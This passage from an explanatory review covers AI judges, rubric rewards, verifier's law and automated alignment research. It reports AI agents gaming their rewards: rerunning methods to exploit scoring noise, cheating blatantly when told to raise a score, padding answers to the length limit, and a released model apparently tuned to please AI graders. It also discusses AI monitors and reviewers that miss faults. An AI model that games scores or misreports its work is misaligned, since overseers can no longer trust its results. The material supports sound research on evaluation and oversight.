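The difference was much smaller on HealthBench questions. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the original model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But that balance can't explain the ratings given without rubrics, because the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria. The kind of question probably also matters.

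### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Later in 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues argued in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training tolerates erroneous rewards, which seems to contradict the Scale AI study. They tested 12 judges on medical, legal and financial questions. They used three frontier models as reference judges, both to measure each training judge's accuracy and to score the trained models.

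The table shows some of the HealthBench results for Qwen3 8B, another small open-weight model.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judges | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 43% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 37% |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B, judging its own answers | 76% | 11% |
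| No rubric training | – | 33% |

The most accurate judge in this table produced one of the smaller gains. Gemma 4 26B came within one percentage point of the best judge on average across all the comparisons, and cost about 45 cents per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference judge. But Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so it might not do as well in another project.

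The title also overstates the results. When LFM2 24B judged the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, that model's answers shrank to about one token (a word or part of a word). Training on Qwen3 8B's own judgements also failed badly, even though Qwen3 8B agreed respectably with the reference judges. Plesner and colleagues could not identify why.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

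| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen2.5, mainly 7B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B |
| Training judges | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B | Twelve, including GPT-OSS-120B but not GPT-4o-mini |
| Training rubrics | Mostly generated by AI | Written by professionals |
| Errors examined | Credit that a whole panel rejects | Overall disagreement, combining wrong credit and wrong refusals |
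| Main measures | Rejected share of new credits, and preferences without the rubric | Final score on the rubric |

A cheap judge isn't necessarily weak. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the cheapest judges that Plesner and colleagues used, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel at least 90% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in the Scale AI study.

Whether a grader's mistakes are random or systematic also matters. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which random mistakes in up to 20% of unit-test results lowered a model's performance by only about one percentage point. Random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, so they tend to average out over many attempts. But a judge that always accepts "can be serious" as a recommendation for emergency care rewards the same shortcut every time. The judges in the newer study made mistakes of this sort, and a single agreement score doesn't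 distinguish them from harmless ones.

The two studies mostly agree where their measures overlap. Both found that training with a mediocre judge can raise a model's score on rubrics the model didn't train with, but they differ on how closely the judge's accuracy predicts the result. Plesner and colleagues have better evidence on this question because they compared 12 judges rather than two, although neither study repeated its runs enough to rule out chance.

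Plesner and colleagues cannot show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics ignore, because their reference judges used the same rubrics. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The extra length could be useful detail or padding, and Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking.

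The studies mainly test different things and don't contradict each other. A developer can reasonably save money by using a cheap judge after checking it against stronger ones. Finding omissions requires a separate comparison in which people or models grade the answers without the rubric.

Released models may have related problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

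### Changing the reward

One way to reduce model judges' errors is to use the judges less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need judgement. For example, if a question asked for a child's dose, a language model would copy the amount from the answer, and a program would compare it with the correct amount. The language model isn't shown the correct amount, so it can't copy that by mistake.

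The method also gives no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion, so answer C in the chest-pain example would score 0 instead of 0.5. Compared with training on final answers alone, the full method raised average scores on 15 tests of questions about images by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. It also reduced undeserved credit.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the rubric during training. In their short-story experiments, a model trained on a fixed rubric earned nearly the maximum reward, but its stories were not consistently better than the original model's. They therefore had the judge compare two stories on one criterion at a time, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight.

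People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence of quality than a higher rubric score, because the training reward did not come from these people. But every criterion came from a list prepared in advance, so the method can still miss a fault that nobody listed.

### Judging research proposals

Nobody can write a complete checklist for a good research idea, so a judge has to form an overall opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research, which AI companies may want to automate.

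Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among confident judgements made after the discussions. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals and an estimated agreement of 77%.

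The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. At 60% agreement, the model's preference for a proposal multiplies the odds that the researchers prefer it by 1.5, compared with about 3.3 for another researcher's preference. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, despite strong results on other benchmarks.

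Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that future models could close the gap with human researchers. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it, since a direct answer can still be unlikely to work.

The wording of the instructions can also change a judge's verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' opinions of research proposals with experts' labels. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Its approval raised the odds that a proposal was sound by about 6% under the ordinary prompt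 and 70% under the stricter one.

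## When automated checking carries over from software to other fields

A developer can test a patch in minutes, but the only sure way to test a research proposal is to carry it out. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that differences like this largely determine what AI can learn. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, because once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, a program can check any number of solutions.

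### Wei's five conditions

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the check can handle many solutions at once.
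4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Graded scores: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

Much recent progress fits this account. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, came in a field where checking is almost perfect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautions that tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary's actions.

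Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have so far solved them. This is weaker support than it seems, because there are few well-known hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. As Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular.

Software meets the five conditions unevenly. It does best on speed and scale, because most tests finish quickly and a developer can run thousands of them in parallel. But some faults take years to appear, like the error in Django's flush method that surfaced on a newer version of Python. Agreement on the truth is less consistent. One hidden test in SWE-bench requires the answer "0-0-0", which nobody could work out from the issue, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

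"Low noise" can mean few random errors or few blind spots. A test suite makes few random errors, since the same program normally gets the same result every time. But it has blind spots, so a pass on SWE-bench Verified multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by only about 1.9 to 2.8. Blind spots also harm training more than random errors do, because random errors tend to average out.

Graded scores are often missing too, since a patch usually just passes or fails. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, but that ranks models, while the condition calls for ranking two solutions to one problem. The difference matters when a task is so hard that a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, because a batch of 64 attempts then has only a 0.6% chance of containing a success. In every other batch, all the attempts get the same score, so training has no better attempt to favour.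 Counting the share of tests passed would give a graded score, but unfinished work can score highly. In SWE-CoWork, the best agents passed most of the tests for new behaviour but completed few assignments.

### Four more conditions that software usually meets

Programmers can take some things for granted that people in other fields cannot.

**The check is run on the product itself.** A software test normally runs the same program that users will run. A chemist may test a drug on cells in a dish, but many drugs that work there fail in people. Software has exceptions too. Thompson's backdoor escaped review because people read the source code, and the backdoor was only in the compiled program that computers ran.

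**Trials are reversible.** SWE-bench restores the project before every attempt, so a disastrous patch does no lasting damage. If a company released the same patch, it could delete customers' records. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including irreversible mistakes and limited resources. Messiness hindered AI agents more than people, although agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that whether there is a test oracle is the most important question for very long tasks, and that real software work often has "no referee to check your work".

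Automated checking carries over more easily when repeated runs give the same result. Programmers treat a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on the same code, as a defect. In a laboratory, some variation between measurements is normal, and halving the random error takes four times as many measurements.

**Someone has written down what to expect.** *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that no program can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem without the answer key, and that checking without it can be almost as hard as solving the problem. Test cases play a similar role for software. A lab can supply them during training, but a user who describes a program in plain language usually supplies none, so the agent has to guess them from the request. In *SWE-Proof*, agents that received a correct specification scored higher, which suggests that this information helps.

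AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei discusses, works on problems that meet nearly all nine conditions. It proposes many solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The arrangement is the answer, a bad attempt does no harm, measuring it gives the same result each time, and the goal can be stated in one sentence. The system doesn't need to learn anything that applies elsewhere, because one good solution to an unsolved problem is valuable in itself.

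### Whether checking is generally easier than producing

Wei thinks some tasks are easier to check than others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) writes that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, believes solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth thinks this belief explains most of their disagreements about AI, but calls this account a best guess and says Christiano might not put it in the same terms.

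The belief matters because it affects how much work people can safely hand over. If checking is easy, a customer can reject bad work without being able to do the job. People could likewise give AI the work of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and check the results. Christiano has explored a scheme in which a person splits a question among AI assistants, who split their parts among further assistants until each piece is tiny, but it works only if those at each level can tell good answers from bad ones.

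Several readers defended this view in the comments on Wentworth's essay. One argued that a buyer only has to judge whether a product is worth having, not find every possible improvement to it, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they could not do themselves. The same reader added that first attempts at a software problem usually fail, so passing the tests without doing anything strange is significant evidence that a program works.

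Wentworth replies that most household goods, such as keyboards, refrigerators and flip-flops, have flaws that buyers don't notice but would gladly pay to avoid. Thorough research would usually reveal these flaws, but buyers don't know where to look, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Alignment research by AI could be flawed in the same way, and people could accept it because they don't know which questions to ask.

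In the discussion, Wentworth describes a contractor who delivers a large block of C code to a customer, who wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Formal verification could help, but describing the requirements formally may take as much work as writing the program. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that is launched only once. If it fails, a worker may never learn whether their own part was at fault, so even a clear final result can be a poor check on each worker's part.

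Part of the disagreement comes from confusing confirming a known flaw with approving a program. Confirming a known flaw is easy because anyone can rerun the exploit or failing test that exposes it. Approving a program is harder because it requires searching for flaws that nobody has reported and ruling them out. A layperson can see whether photos load on a site like Instagram, but not whether a stranger can read its database, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly tell whether such a site works holds only for what users can see.

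For everyday software, the evidence favours Wentworth. SWE-ABS found some of the gaps in SWE-bench's tests only by planting faults, and the AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did barely better than chance. Christiano's view, as Wentworth presents it, fits formal mathematics much better, because there a program can check a proof that nobody could read, provided people have agreed on a short statement of what to prove.

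Household goods are weaker evidence, because Wentworth doesn't say how many products had serious flaws, and a product can be worth buying even if it has some. One reader suggested that the dangerous cases are those where a reviewer is confident but wrong, and expected these to be rare with good reviewers. On SWE-bench Verified, where tests take the place of a reviewer, auditors judged 11% to 20% of passing patches wrong. That error rate would be tolerable for a draft that someone will test further, but not for software that controls a dangerous machine.

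### Five fields compared

The table applies all nine conditions to one typical task in each field: proving a given statement in Lean, fixing a reported bug, using a robot to find a recipe for a chemical, checking a claim against published sources, and deciding whether a patient should restart a blood thinner after a bleed.

| Condition | Formal mathematics | Ordinary software | Automated laboratory | Factual look-up | Clinical judgement |
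|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes. The rules of logic decide. | Partly. Bug reports leave choices open. | Mostly. Chemists agree on what a high yield is. | Partly. Sources may be silent or conflict. | Often not. Physicians disagree, and patients want different things. |
| Speed | High. Most proofs take seconds or minutes. | High. Most tests do too. | Medium. A reaction may take hours or days. | Medium. Searching is quick, careful reading is not. | Low. A stroke may come years later. |
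| Scale | High. More computers check more proofs. | High. More computers run more tests. | Limited. Each trial needs equipment and materials. | High for AI judges, low for people. | Low. Each trial needs patients. |
| Low noise | Yes, apart from rare bugs in checkers. | Partly. Results are steady but tests have blind spots. | Partly. Samples and instruments vary. | Partly. Judges misread sources, and sources contain errors. | No. One patient's recovery proves little. |
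| Graded scores | No. A proof with a gap is not a proof. | Sometimes. Speed gives a scale, a bug fix often doesn't. | Yes. A yield of 62% beats 60%. | Partly. A long answer can earn a share of its claims. | Partly. Rubrics give points, but people dispute the weights. |
| Thing checked is thing delivered | Yes, if the formal statement is right. | Mostly. Real users bring new inputs. | Partly. A recipe may fail in a factory. | Mostly. Splitting a claim can change its meaning. | No. Graders score the advice, but the patient's health is the goal. |
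| Reversible trials | Yes. A failed proof harms nobody. | Yes in testing, not always after release. | Partly. Trials use up materials and can cause accidents. | Yes, until someone acts on the answer. | No. A doctor can't undo a bleed. |
| Exact repetition | Yes. The same file gets the same verdict. | Nearly. Some tests are flaky. | No. Two runs differ slightly. | Not always. Pages and facts change. | No. The patient has changed by the next attempt. |
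| Written expectation | Yes. The statement comes before the proof. | Partly. Tests cover some of it. | Mostly. The target is clear, unwanted side effects less so. | Only if someone has prepared a key. | Partly. Guidelines don't fit every patient. |

Adding up the favourable cells would be misleading because some shortcomings are much easier to fix than others. A laboratory can buy more robots and repeat its measurements. A chemist can search for a better recipe with an imperfect instrument, then test the few best candidates carefully before anyone relies on them. But if a stroke is five years away, spending more money won't let researchers observe it sooner.

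Tasks in the same field can also differ widely in how many of the conditions they meet. Calculating a child's dose from a known weight is a medical task that meets nearly all of them, while deciding whether a software project should offer a feature meets few.

### A laboratory whose experiments are training runs

The best-documented case here of experiments serving as the check comes from AI research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, such as deception and flattery. Each experiment trained a real model and measured what it did afterwards:

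1. Five agents worked in parallel on one kind of behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions.
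5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The program then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring the rest. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

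For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and it still helped on larger models. It also usually did better in Petri, a set of simulated conversations in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. These results address the worry that the automated check might not measure what was wanted, since a method that works only on the benchmark it was tuned for would be of little use.

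The agents' ideas also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed any. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy results exaggerates success. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. That is too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but it could matter where results are closer.

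Some agents tried to exploit this noise by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which would gain a programmer nothing on a deterministic test. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases were reruns of this kind.

The experiment's checks were also weak where its measurements were coarse. To protect the models' general abilities, the evaluator rejected any method that caused a clear drop in knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but it used so few questions that it could miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Measured instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but the fact that all ten methods showed one suggests a real decline.

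Testing 1,601 methods was possible because each trial was short. At half an hour each, they need about 800 hours of training, which five processors can finish in a week. If each trial took a week, as some experiments in chemistry or biology do, five workstations would need more than six years.

Automatic scoring doesn't guarantee success even when the experiments are quick. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the scores often didn't reflect the intent of the question. Researchers who read the agents' long technical records often misunderstood what had happened.

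### Whether skill spreads to work that is hard to check

If training on checkable tasks also makes models better at other work, the nine conditions matter less. To test this cleanly, researchers would train only one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics and code, then compare the copies on work that no program can score. Most of the evidence instead comes from released models, whose developers changed many things at once.

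Smaller experiments show some transfer between related tasks. Lu and colleagues trained a model to write better tests, and it also became better at fixing bugs. In the automated alignment study, methods tuned on several benchmarks carried over to new ones, but methods tuned on a single benchmark did not. Variety seems to help, although the new benchmarks measured the same kind of behaviour and could also be scored automatically. However, after rubric training, a medical model scored better on its rubrics, but the same graders rated its answers less favourably when they judged without the rubrics.

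*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 report, compares AI progress on tasks that are easy to score and tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The harder-to-score tasks included designing new tests of AI models and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models scored the arguments less well than people did.

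Models are improving at designing tests, though. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can perhaps meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This difficulty results from having no automatic check.

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In one benchmark, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal assignments, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste,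 conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence about work that is truly hard to check, because a benchmark needs a way to score answers. The philosophy benchmark compares models' scores with experts' scores, which serve as an answer key. Other figures Todd cites, such as spending on legal AI and sales of partly AI-written books, measure how much people use AI, not whether its work is right. TASTE also used experts' opinions as the answer key, and most models performed close to chance at comparing research proposals.

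Progress on hard-to-check tasks does not show that skill has spread from mathematics and code, because companies also train models directly on human ratings and rubrics, and newer models may know more. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that feedback from experiments and proofs would make an AI good at conceptual work only by luck, but that companies will have commercial reasons to train that skill because ordinary science depends on it. Models could therefore keep improving at hard-to-check work even if little skill transfers.

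Agents' success rates vary widely even among software tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for work its researchers gave to agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Coding is generally considered checkable, so difficulty and unfamiliar code evidently matter too.

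METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

More skilled AI agents would still make errors that go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that researchers who rely on AI for safety work could conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. This could happen when they combine many results that nobody can check well. The studies may share assumptions and methods, and the agents that produce them may share training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

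Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption misleads them all, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in twenty.
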